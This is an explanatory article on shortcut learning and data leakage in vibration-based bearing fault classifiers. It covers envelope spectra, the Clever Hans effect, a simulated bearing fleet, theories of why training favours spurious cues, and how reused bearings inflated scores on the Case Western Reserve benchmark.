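# Shortcut learning in machine fault classifiers

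## How fault classifiers work and what counts as a shortcut

A fault classifier is a model that uses sensor measurements from a machine to predict whether the machine is sound or faulty, and often which part has failed. Maintenance teams want such models because catching a fault early costs less than an unplanned stop. Researchers have built many, and a good share score close to 100% on public test data, but some of those scores are misleading. A model can reach the right answer by relying on something that merely accompanied the fault in the data, such as the speed at which engineers happened to run the damaged machine. Such a cue is called a shortcut, and learning to rely on it is called shortcut learning. A model that does this may be useless on the next machine.

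### From the sensor to the score

Classifiers for rotating machinery mostly work on vibration. An accelerometer fixed to the casing measures acceleration thousands of times a second, producing a long series of numbers. Someone then has to label each recording with the right answer. This is easy in a laboratory, because the engineers made the damage themselves. For Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center*, a public collection of recordings, engineers cut small pits into bearing parts with electrical discharges, put the bearings back into a two-horsepower motor and recorded its vibration at loads from zero to three horsepower.

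A model needs many examples, so researchers cut each recording into short segments. A ten-second vibration recording with 12,000 measurements a second yields 100 examples, each a tenth of a second long and containing 1,200 measurements. All 100 have the same label and come from one bearing in one machine running at one speed.

The model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, θ, to compute a guess f_θ(x) from each segment x. A loss function L measures how far the guess is from the label y, and training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over the N training segments, (1/N) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i). Any pattern that helps predict the labels can lower this loss, whether or not it reflects the physics of a crack, and training tends to favour the pattern that is easiest to learn.

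A model can also lower the loss by memorising its examples, so researchers hold some data back. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement: a training set for adjusting θ, a validation set for choosing settings such as the size of the model, and a test set reserved for one final evaluation. A segment-wise split assigns segments to these sets at random. A condition-wise split puts some speeds or loads in the training set and others in the test set, though the same bearing may appear in both. A bearing-wise split keeps all the data from each physical bearing in a single set. Vieira and colleagues favour the bearing-wise split, arguing that a test should resemble the model's eventual use and that machines in use eventually get new bearings.

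The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy depends on how common faults are. If 5% of recordings are faulty, a model that labels every recording "healthy" is 95% accurate. Many studies therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The model gives each recording a number for how faulty it looks, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty recording gets a higher number than a randomly chosen healthy one. For example, if three faulty recordings get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two healthy ones get 0.7 and 0.2, the faulty recording ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random guessing gives 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The AUROC depends only on the ranking and not on the alarm threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing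 models, but a plant has to choose one threshold to use in practice.

### How a bearing defect shows itself

A ball bearing consists of an inner ring on the shaft, an outer ring in the housing, and balls that run between them in grooves called races, with a cage to keep them apart. If the outer race has a pit, every ball that rolls over it gives the structure a small knock. Geometry sets the interval between knocks. The cage carries the balls round at somewhat less than half the speed of the shaft, (f_shaft/2)(1 − (d/D) cos φ), where d is the diameter of a ball, D the pitch diameter (that of the circle through the balls' centres) and φ the contact angle, which is zero when the load acts at right angles to the shaft. With n balls, the number that pass a fixed point on the outer race each second is

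f = (n/2) f_shaft (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

The 6205, a common bearing size, has 9 balls, each 7.938 mm in diameter, according to *6205 Series*, a data page from the manufacturer NSK. Its pitch diameter is about 39 mm, so d/D is about 0.203. At 1,797 revolutions a minute, the shaft turns 29.95 times a second. With φ at zero, the formula gives 4.5 × 29.95 × 0.797, or about 107 knocks a second, so a segment of a tenth of a second contains about 11. For a pit on the inner race, the formula has a plus sign in place of the minus, as shown in *HUST bearing* (2023), which presents a data set from Hanoi. The rate then rises to about 162 knocks a second.

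The ordinary spectrum of the vibration often has no clear spike at 107 Hz, because the sensor picks up each knock only through the structure, which rings at its own natural frequencies. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023) gives the standard model, x(t) = h(t) ∗ i(t), where i(t) is the train of knocks and h(t) is the structure's response to a single knock. The star stands for convolution, which means that each knock starts a new copy of the ringing and the copies add up. In the frequency domain, the convolution becomes a product, X(f) = H(f) · I(f). H is the transfer function, the factor by which the structure amplifies or damps each frequency between the source and the sensor. It depends on the machine and the position of the sensor. The same pit in a heavier housing therefore gives a different spectrum, and a model trained on spectra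 from one housing cannot distinguish features caused by the pit from those caused by the housing.

Engineers avoid much of this problem by using the envelope spectrum. If someone strikes a bell 107 times a second, the pitch depends on the bell, but the loudness of any bell would rise and fall 107 times a second. A band-pass filter first keeps a range of frequencies in which the structure rings. *Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery Using Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) used 300 to 2,000 Hz. The lower limit excludes the first four harmonics of the shaft speed, which was up to about 60 Hz, so they end near 240 Hz. The Hilbert transform then shifts every component of the filtered signal x(t) by a quarter of a cycle to give x̂(t), and √(x² + x̂²) gives the envelope, which is the outline of the ringing. Finally, a Fourier transform breaks the envelope into its frequencies, and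 an outer-race pit appears as peaks at 107 Hz and its multiples. In the Hanoi recordings described in *HUST bearing*, a healthy bearing has no clear peaks at these frequencies.

The envelope spectrum method has limits. Real fault frequencies can differ from the formula by up to 2%, according to *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (2023), and recordings of damaged balls often show signs of race faults too, according to *Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with a Spectrum Searching Method* (2015). Some faults produce no visible peak at all. These limits are a good reason to use classifiers that learn their own signs of damage. They also mean that when a classifier outperforms the envelope spectrum, its score alone doesn't show whether it found a subtler trace of the fault or something unrelated to it.

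### Clever Hans, and why the test set does not notice

Researchers often call a model of the unrelated sort a "Clever Hans", after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to do sums and tap out the answers with a hoof, and a commission of thirteen found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans by varying what the questioner knew and what the horse could see, and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911). Hans was right 90 to 100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% of the time when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, he got 89% of 56 questions right when he managed to see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he did not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number.

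An earlier set of blinders was too small, and Hans could sometimes see around them. In 39 of the 108 trials with these blinders, Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner, and Hans answered correctly in 72% of those 39. Anyone who counted the doubtful trials as blind, as von Osten did, would have found that Hans was right about half the time without seeing anyone, and concluded that he didn't need visual signs. Testing a fault classifier on a bearing that also appears in its training data causes a similar problem, because the test seems to rule out a shortcut that the classifier can still use.

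Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped this and many similar failures as shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of this kind but no better than chance once the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned to classify by location. People would have used shape, but location worked equally well on the training pictures, as did the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

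Suppose that every faulty recording in a collection contains mains hum and no healthy one does. One model detects the knocks of the balls and another detects the hum. Both have an accuracy and an AUROC of 100% on segments from this collection, and testing them on ten times as many such segments would not distinguish them. If hum and fault go together in 98% of the segments, the hum detector has an accuracy of 98%, and only the remaining 2% provide evidence against it. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that the validation set commonly has the same flaw, so a researcher who picks the model with the best validation score may well pick the hum detector.

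There are two ways to distinguish a model that relies on the hum from one that relies on the fault. One is to test them on a recording that contains only one of the two, such as a damaged bearing without the hum. The other is to examine which parts of the input each model used. Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and for a photograph the scores make a heat map. Scores over a raw vibration signal are almost unreadable, so *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* recomputes them for the envelope spectrum, where an engineer can check whether the high scores fall at the fault frequency. Attribution shows which parts of the signal mattered, but determining whether the fault produced them takes knowledge of the machine.

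### Neighbouring terms

The literature conflates several terms that the hum helps to separate. The hum is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training and test data, but that the fault does not produce and that need not predict the label elsewhere. The statistical link between such a cue and the label is a spurious correlation. *UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers, formalizes this as an attribute a and a label y for which P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y) in the training data. This inequality alone is too broad, because the peak at 107 Hz, which the fault does produce, also satisfies it. Determining whether the fault produces a cue requires information beyond these statistics.

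A spurious correlation may also do no harm. If the technicians recorded every damaged gearbox in the afternoon, the hour correlates with the label, but a model that receives only vibration data cannot use the hour. A model can also fail to use a cue that is available to it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious correlations in sound data and found that models had learned four of them.

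A confounder is a common cause of the cue and the label. Old compressors run hotter and also break down more often, so age links temperature to faults even though the heat did not cause them. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) describe two other origins of spurious correlations. The label can cause the cue, as when an engineer runs a machine slowly because they know it is damaged. Selection can also create the correlation. If a plant archives recordings only when the machine is faulty or running fast, every healthy recording comes from a fast machine. Delzer and Bender instead use "confounder" for the misleading cue itself, such as a watermark on a photograph.

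A held-out test set reveals overfitting. A gearbox model that has memorised the random noise in its training segments does badly on new segments from the same recordings, whereas a model that relies on a shortcut can still do well on them. Distribution shift is a change in the data between training and use, as when a pump that used to move water now moves oil. A shift often exposes a shortcut, but it can also cause a model without one to fail, for example if the thicker fluid masks the signs of damage.

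Data leakage is a flaw in collecting, preparing or splitting the data that lets a model score well without learning the task. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) distinguish eight types and found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. Leakage can inflate a score without any shift in the data, for example when copies of one fan recording are in both the training and the test set. A model can also use a shortcut without leakage. Suppose a company randomly samples its compressors, trains a model on some and tests it on others. A model that relies on temperature works in that fleet, and the test correctly measures its performance there. But it fails in another fleet, where a hot climate warms the new machines too. Kapoor and Narayanan treat such a failure in a different population as related to leakage but distinct from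 it.

What counts as leakage depends on what the researcher claims. Recordings of the same turbine can appear in both the training and test sets if the claim is about that turbine alone, but this is leakage if the claim is about turbines in general. Vieira and colleagues also count interference that appears only in the fault recordings as leakage, even when the data are split by bearing.

### When the operating mode gets in the way

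A change of speed or load can alter a signal as much as a fault does. The operating condition is the speed, load or similar setting during a recording. A whole plant has operating modes, which are distinct regimes with their own set points and typical sensor values. An operating-mode artifact is a pattern that the mode or condition causes and that happens to line up with the fault labels. Suppose a chemical plant makes two grades of product at different temperatures, and all its records of a sticking valve come from weeks when it made grade B. A model may learn grade B's temperatures as the sign of a sticking valve, which is a shortcut in the full sense because the model detects the mode instead of the fault. It will then report the fault whenever the plant makes grade B and miss it when the plant makes grade A.

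A model makes a different error when it learns a genuine sign of damage only in the form it takes in one operating mode. The outer-race peak lies at 107 Hz when the shaft turns at 1,797 revolutions a minute. At 1,200 revolutions a minute, the same formula puts it at about 72 Hz, so a model that relies on energy at 107 Hz will miss the pit. The term "shortcut" doesn't quite fit here, because the fault did produce the cue. Rescaling the frequency axis by the shaft speed may be enough to correct the error.

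A detector can also mistake a new mode for a fault. This happens mainly with detectors that train only on healthy recordings and flag whatever differs from them. Their training data has no fault labels for a mode to correlate with. When the plant introduces a grade C, every reading differs from the old normal and the alarm goes off. The AUROC may not reveal the problem. If the fault scores of healthy and faulty recordings all rise together, the ranking within grade C stays the same even though every healthy recording exceeds the old threshold.

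A fall in the score does not show which error the classifier is making. In *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, a convolutional network trained at one shaft speed caught 96% of real faults at that speed and 58% at another, with almost no false alarms, which is consistent with learning the fault signature too narrowly. A simpler network missed more than half of the faults at the new speed, and about half of its alarms were false, which is consistent with several explanations. To decide between them, an engineer needs healthy recordings from the operating mode in which the faults occurred and faulty recordings from the other modes. A plant that has had the fault in only one mode cannot supply those faulty recordings.

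## A simulated fleet of bearings in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows how accurately a perfect classifier could detect faults in real recordings, so a score of 99% may come from an excellent model or from a shortcut. Vieira and colleagues removed this uncertainty by simulating a fleet of 48 bearings. They generated 40 samples from each bearing, 1,920 in all, each a list of 51 numbers, or features. Three are fault features, which vary around 0 in a healthy bearing and around 1.5 in a faulty one. Their noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the values for healthy and faulty bearings overlap a good deal. The other 48 features are identity features, one per bearing. A bearing's own identity feature has the value 8, which shows which bearing produced the sample but has nothing to do with its health.

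### The best honest score

Call a model honest if it uses only the three fault features. The best such model compares how probable the three values are in a faulty bearing with how probable they are in a healthy one. If A is the faulty mean of 1.5 and X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the three values, the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is

A(X₁ + X₂ + X₃) − 3A²/2

Healthy and faulty bearings are equally common in the simulation, so the model should classify a bearing as faulty whenever this expression is positive, which happens when the average of the three values exceeds A/2, or 0.75. No other rule based on the fault features makes fewer errors.

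Averaging three values reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1/√3, about 0.58. The cut at 0.75 is equally far from both means, at 0.75 × √3, or about 1.30 of these smaller standard deviations. Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lies less than z standard deviations above its mean, so the accuracy is

Φ(0.75 × √3) ≈ 90.3%

With one fault feature the same calculation gives 77.3%, and with two it gives 85.6%.

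A model that scores clearly above 90.3% must be using something other than the fault, because the fault features don't contain enough information for a higher score. On 1,000 independent test samples the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so chance could explain a score of 91% but not 97%. A score below the ceiling doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a model that recognises 70% of the bearings and guesses on the rest would score 85%. The ceiling also assumes that the model classifies each sample separately. If it could average all 40 samples from a bearing, it would almost never be wrong, even using only the fault features.

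### One model, two tests

Vieira and colleagues trained two kinds of model on these data. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of a fault. A decision tree classifies a sample through a series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the first fault feature exceeds 0.75, and theirs used at most three checks per sample. They tested each trained model, without retraining it, on new samples from the training bearings and on samples from other bearings. Many earlier comparisons retrained the model on a different split, which usually also left fewer bearings for training, so a fall in the score could have come from the change of test or from the smaller training set.

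Logistic regression did better than the tree on bearings in the training set, but the tree did better on new bearings once the training set contained at least four. Anyone who chose between the two models by testing them only on the training bearings would have picked the wrong one.

The reversal occurs because the models can use the identity features in different ways. Logistic regression can classify all the training bearings perfectly by giving a positive weight to the identity feature of every faulty bearing and a negative weight to that of every healthy one. An unseen bearing's identity feature carries no information about its health, so the model has to rely on its weights for the fault features. Training may have set these weights badly because the identity features were already enough to separate faulty bearings from healthy ones.

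The tree has too few splits to single out every bearing. Suppose there are 12 training bearings, six of them faulty. A split on one identity feature singles out one bearing, and calling that bearing faulty and the rest healthy is right for 7 of the 12, or 58%. A split on one fault feature is right 77% of the time, so the tree uses that first. If it cuts each of the three fault features at 0.75 and takes the majority vote, it is right 86.9% of the time on both seen and unseen bearings. This is slightly below the ceiling because a vote ignores how far each value lies from the cut. With only two training bearings, one healthy and one faulty, a single identity split separates them perfectly, and the tree takes the shortcut too. A much deeper tree could also single out every bearing, so the tree's advantage comes from the limit on its splits.

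Vieira and colleagues suspect that a similar reversal explains part of the reported success of deep networks in this field. On two of their four real data sets, a simpler model beat the network they tried.

Training on more bearings weakens the shortcut, and the first step of training shows why. Suppose logistic regression starts with all its weights at zero and learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of (label − ½) × feature, with faulty labelled 1 and healthy 0. For a fault feature this average is 0.375, however many bearings there are. For the identity feature of one faulty bearing among n it is 4/n, because only that bearing's samples contribute. After a step of size 1, the gap between the average faulty and average healthy scores is 3 × 0.375 × 1.5, or about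 1.7, from the three fault features together and 64/n from the identity features. The identity gap is 16 with four training bearings and 2.7 with 24, and it equals the fault gap at about 38. Recording each bearing for longer changes neither gap. Vieira and colleagues found that adding real bearings also improved the results, even when they kept the number of training samples fixed.

### Why training favours strong, easy cues

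In this simulation, a model that uses only the real signs of a fault misclassifies 9.7% of the training samples. The identity features can remove those errors, which explains why training would favor them. It is harder to explain why models also use shortcuts when the real signs of a fault are enough for a perfect score.

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes tests on data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly, but one needed a single straight cut to separate the classes and the others needed several. The networks relied on the simple feature alone. Scrambling it reduced the AUROC to 50%, while scrambling all the others left it at 100%, even when there were 249 of them. The networks were able to learn the complicated features, because they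 again reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was removed.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a different explanation, which works even if the real signs are as simple as the shortcut. Imagine 1,000 pumps whose faults are perfectly recognisable from their vibration. In 950 of them the speed also matches the label, with faulty pumps running slowly and healthy ones fast, and in 50 it is the other way round. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and uses the sign of the total. Many sets of weights classify every pump correctly. Gradient descent, if it runs long enough, tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, the one that gives every pump a score of at least 1 on the correct side with the smallest overall weights. The argument then has three steps:

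1. Classifying all 1,000 pumps by vibration alone takes large weights, because a big collection contains some hard cases that lie close to the boundary.
2. Classifying only the 50 exceptions by vibration takes much smaller weights, because so few pumps include fewer hard cases.
3. It is therefore cheaper to let speed take care of the 950 and to use small vibration weights for the 50. The maximum-margin classifier does this, although vibration alone would have been enough.

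Nagarajan and colleagues turn this into bounds on the weight w of the shortcut. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for everything, and let the shortcut take the values +1 and −1. Then

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. A pump with a score of 1 then drops to −0.2 or lower when its speed changes sides, so it is misclassified. If r is 0.9, w is at most 0.11, and the same change lowers the score by at most 0.22, which leaves the pump correctly classified. The first step is based on an observation by Nagarajan and colleagues, who measured how the weights grow with the number of examples in image data but did not prove that they must.

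Nagarajan and colleagues also found a second way that models come to rely on shortcuts, which doesn't require hard cases. Early in training, when the model gets every example about equally wrong, each step changes the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label. For the pumps, 2p − 1 is 0.9, compared with 1 for a perfect cue. Later steps correct this very slowly, because examples that the model already classifies well hardly affect the weights. The shortcut's influence relative to the real cue can shrink as slowly as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so it can take until step 1,000,000 to halve the influence it had at step 1,000. To isolate this effect, they duplicated the examples that agreed with a shortcut until these outnumbered the exceptions by ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the hard cases, but the networks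 still came to rely more on the shortcut.

Neither result applies directly to the simulated bearings, because both assume that the real signs of a fault predict the label perfectly. They are more relevant to a bearing with a large pit, where a model could predict the label from those signs without a shortcut.

### Where the theories disagree

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) supports the margin explanation. It objects that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and doesn't explain why a model fails to learn the better cue later. Simplicity measured by the number of straight cuts needed also can't explain a preference between the fault and identity features, since each needs only one.

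Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, disagree that the margin is the only major cause. They found that networks still preferred shortcuts when training penalised large margins, and they point to the number of examples that share a cue and how much those examples vary. They solve one case exactly, in which a linear model fits groups of examples that lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin. A group with a share π of the data gets a weight of π/(σ² + π), where σ² is the variance within the groups. If σ² is 1, a group with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% gets 0.09. If σ² is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, so group size hardly matters. On this account, noise in factory recordings makes an imbalance in the data more harmful.

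Findings also differ on whether further training helps. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a small network that had to learn whether two yes-or-no inputs differ, while a third input usually matched the answer. They proved that if exceptions to this shortcut are rare enough, the network ends up almost always right when the shortcut is right and almost always wrong when it isn't, even with enough training examples to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut. The network learns the shortcut first and becomes confident about most examples, which then stop moving it towards the real rule. In simulations with more exceptions, the network did learn the real rule later, though some of its neurons kept the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) similarly reports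 that colour is learned before shape in coloured digits, but adds that randomness in the data can keep colour dominant.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* how such a late correction can fail. In their experiment, a shortcut matched the label in 90% of the training examples. Without noise specific to each example, the model first used the shortcut and then moved to the real cue, because nothing else could explain the exceptions. When each example had its own noise, the model memorised the exceptions by their noise and kept the shortcut. Vibration recordings also have plenty of individual noise. The problem is worse in the simulated fleet, where each bearing is either always healthy or always faulty, so the training data contain no exceptions to start a correction.

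Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, shift the question from training time to the amount of data. They treat a model as a way to compress the labels, with a total cost in bits of

(bits to describe the model) + (number of examples) × (bits wasted per example)

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe plus 0.20 extra bits per example, and the real rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.05 per example. The shortcut needs fewer bits in total up to 6,000 examples, after which the real rule does. More data can also do harm, by making it worthwhile to memorise a complicated cue that predicts the training labels even better. In tests with watermarked digits, networks switched to the watermarks later when there were more distinct patterns to memorise. Across all the tests, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Individual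 bearings resemble the watermarks, because more recordings of the same bearings make memorising them more worthwhile, while adding bearings increases the number of bits needed to memorise them.

This account gives more reason for optimism about data than LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem. An ideal compressor would adopt the real rule once enough exceptions had accumulated, whereas actual training can remain stuck with what it learned first. In both cases, learning the real rule depends on the exceptions, and a plant can deliberately collect some.

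### From p to q

The accuracy lost to a shortcut is easy to calculate when a model relies on nothing else, because the model is right whenever the cue agrees with the label. If they agree in a share p of the benchmark recordings and a share q of the recordings from a new plant, the model's accuracy is p on the benchmark and q at the plant. Even though the model is the same, q can't be inferred from p.

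Take a model that calls every slow machine faulty. The benchmark has 500 faulty recordings, 490 of them from slow machines, and 500 healthy ones, 490 of them from fast machines. The cue is right in 980 of the 1,000, so p is 98%. An honest model that is right 90% of the time on both healthy and faulty machines looks clearly worse. Now take 1,000 recordings from a new plant, 50 of them faulty, where half of the machines run slowly whatever their health:

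| Model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Accuracy at the new plant | Faults caught, of 50 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 98% | 50% | 25 | 475 |
| Honest | 90% | 90% | 45 | 95 |

Of the 500 alarms that the speed model raises, 5% are correct, the same share as picking machines at random would give. If the new plant mostly runs its damaged machines fast, q falls below 50% and the operators would do better to reverse every answer. In the simulated fleet, a model that relies only on identity has a p of 100% on the training bearings and a q of about 50% on new ones. Most real models combine cues and lose less accuracy.

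### How real bearings differ from the simulated ones

The simulation gives every bearing one identity feature that no other bearing shares, but real vibration does not separate bearings so cleanly. Vieira and colleagues examined a network trained on real recordings and found that each bearing produced its own pattern across whole blocks of the network's internal features, and that this pattern persisted when the load changed. Other bearings, some with different faults, activated parts of the same blocks. A model may therefore confuse an unseen bearing with a familiar one and give it the same diagnosis, whereas in the simulation an unseen bearing's identity feature is merely uninformative. Real sensors also pick up vibration from neighbouring bearings, so part of a bearing's apparent identity may come from its neighbours.

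The 90.3% ceiling applies only to the simulation, which also idealises the fault features. They have the same strength in every faulty bearing, and the noise in each sample is independent of the noise in the others. A real pit may be barely audible in one bearing and obvious in another. Neighbouring segments of a real recording resemble each other, so 40 real segments carry less information than 40 simulated samples. A real bearing can also start out healthy and fail later, and if the training data include it in both states, its identity no longer determines the label.

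## The Case Western Reserve data: recognising the individual bearing

In the simulated fleet, each bearing had one feature that identified it and therefore revealed its label. The most widely used collection of real bearing recordings, from Case Western Reserve University, has a similar structure by accident. Each damaged bearing has the same single fault in all its recordings, so a model can label them correctly by recognising the bearing, without learning anything about faults.

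### Hundreds of recordings of a few bearings

The university's test motor had two bearings, one at the drive end, where the shaft turns the load, and one at the fan end. In each fault experiment, the engineers put a damaged bearing at one end and a healthy one at the other. Each damaged bearing had a single pit in the inner race, the outer race or a ball. The pits were 7, 14, 21 or 28 mils (thousandths of an inch) across, which is 0.18 to 0.71 mm. The engineers ran the motor with each bearing at four loads, while an accelerometer near each end recorded about ten seconds of vibration, usually at 12,000 measurements a second.

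This procedure gave many recordings of few bearings. Matania, Cohen and colleagues, in *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance*, count 416 recordings but only 12 distinct faults. Vieira and colleagues leave out the largest pits but still count 18 damaged bearings, because they count bearings with the same kind of pit at opposite ends of the motor separately. The collection has only one pair of healthy bearings.

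The four loads add little variety. Between no load and three horsepower, the motor slows from 1,797 to 1,730 revolutions a minute, a change of less than 4%. In a 6205 bearing, the knocks from an outer-race pit slow from 107 to 103 a second. The shape of the pit, and anything else that makes one bearing sound different from another, stays the same in all four recordings.

### Three ways to divide the recordings

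A segment-wise split often puts one segment of a recording in the training set and its neighbour in the test set. If a random 80% of segments go into the training set, a test segment from the middle of a recording has a 96% chance of having at least one neighbour there. Overlapping segments make this worse. To get more examples, some researchers start each segment only 3% of a segment length after the previous one. This is harmless if they split the recordings into training and test data before cutting the segments. Otherwise, the test set fills up with near copies of training segments.

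A condition-wise split of these data usually divides the recordings by load. Each recording is then in either the training set or the test set, but recordings of every damaged bearing appear in both. The test still looks realistic because machines in factories do change load.

The simplest way to split the data by bearing is by pit size, since each size has its own bearings. A researcher might train a model on the 7-mil pits and test it on the other two sizes. But the healthy recordings all come from the same pair of bearings, so dividing them between the training and test sets puts the same healthy bearings in both.

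### How researchers found the problem

In 2015, Smith and Randall applied three established vibration analysis techniques, none of which used machine learning, to the recordings. According to Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024) in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, relatively few recordings showed the classic signs of their fault, and many suggested mechanical looseness instead. For some recordings, none of the techniques could diagnose the fault. The size of the pit also seemed to matter less than how the engineers reassembled the rig after each bearing change. Near-perfect scores on such recordings should have looked suspicious, although a network could in principle find signs that the standard techniques miss.

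Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022), in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, traced the high scores under the split by load to the reuse of bearings. The mistake was easy to make because only a close reading of the university's download page shows that the engineers measured the same bearings at each load, according to Hendriks's thesis on the same work, *Vibrations-Based Machine Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). Researchers had also copied the split from one another to compare their scores.

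Hendriks gave the networks seven possible answers, either healthy or one of three fault types at either end of the motor. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Hendriks tested four network designs, two of them with both raw signals and spectra. Their average accuracies were 85 to 95% when the training and test sets came from different loads, but 36 to 53% when the sets had different pit sizes. The best design in both tests was ResNet, a photograph-recognition network that Hendriks retrained on spectrograms, which are pictures of how the frequencies in a signal change over time. Its average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 53.1%. Other researchers had built two of the remaining designs specifically for cases where the training and test data differ.

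To explain the fall, Hendriks compared simple statistics of the signals, including kurtosis, which measures how spiky a signal is and is about 3 for ordinary random noise. For outer-race faults at the drive end, the kurtosis was 30, 34 and 32 at the three loads, but 11, 3 and 37 for the three pit sizes. Part of this contrast arises because the figure for each load pools all three sizes, and ball faults at the fan end varied more between loads than between sizes. Still, the outer-race figures show that two pits of the same type can produce very different signals. The 14-mil pit, whose vibration is hardly spikier than noise, is one of the faults that Smith and Randall found hard or impossible to diagnose.

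Abburi, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches*, found a smaller fall in accuracy with simpler models. They trained the models on drive-end bearings and tested them on fan-end bearings with 21-mil pits. A naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each feature separately and combines the results, was 69.5% accurate with this split and 85.8% accurate with a random split. The test sets also differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

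They also left healthy recordings from the same pair of bearings in the training, validation and test sets. When the task was only to tell healthy recordings from faulty ones, the same kind of classifier with the same features was right every time. That score doesn't show whether the model recognised health or just those two bearings. Accuracy was also misleading because six out of every seven test segments were faulty, so a model could score 85.7% by calling every segment faulty. Five of the twelve combinations of model and features got that score, with precision and recall that match such a model.

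Rosa and colleagues dealt with the healthy bearings by training separate detectors for inner-race, outer-race and ball faults. A recording of a ball fault can then serve as a negative example for the inner-race detector, so training doesn't need recordings of a fully healthy motor, and they put all of those in the test set. Combining the three detectors to tell whether any fault was present gave an AUROC of 98.8%.

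But one leak remained. When the damaged bearing is at the fan end, the sensor at the drive end records a healthy bearing, and Rosa and colleagues used such recordings as negative examples in both training and testing. The model could still learn to recognise the two healthy bearings. Vieira and colleagues, who included Rosa and Silva, later removed this leak by training with the healthy bearing from one end and testing with the one from the other.

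Matania and colleagues used much simpler classifiers, which makes it easier to see how a split can inflate a score. They reduced each segment to its mean, variance, kurtosis and mean absolute value. One classifier copied the label of the training segment with the most similar values. The other was a random forest, which trained 300 decision trees on random parts of the data and took a majority vote. When segments were split at random, the classifiers' accuracy was close to 90%. It fell considerably when all segments from a recording had to stay on the same side of the split. When all recordings of a fault had to stay together, it fell below that of a model that always predicts the most common training label.

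The random split suits the copying classifier very well because the most similar training segment will often be another piece of the same recording, which always has the right label. Matania and colleagues conclude that both classifiers probably learned nothing about the type of fault. That seems right for these four numbers, none of which measures vibration at the fault frequencies, but better features might have given better results. A score below that of the constant guess is not necessarily worse than chance. If half of the recordings had outer-race faults and a quarter had each of the other two, the constant guess would be right 50% of the time, while random labels in the same proportions would be right 37.5% of the time.

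### Testing the same trained model twice

One objection to all these comparisons is that a stricter split changes the training set as well as the test. Hendriks's training set had 18 damaged bearings with one recording each when he trained on one load, but six with three recordings each when he trained on one pit size. The number of recordings was the same, but the second set had less variety because it had fewer bearings.

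The variety of bearings in the training set affects performance. In experiments by Rosa and colleagues, the average AUROC was 91.1% with two thirds of the damaged bearings in the training set and 79.8% with one third. When they used two thirds of the bearings but only half of each recording, which made the training set as small as it was with one third, the AUROC was 90.4%. Training on fewer bearings can therefore lower the AUROC by 11 points even when the rules for separating training and test data stay the same. The earlier studies could not separate this loss from the effect of a shortcut.

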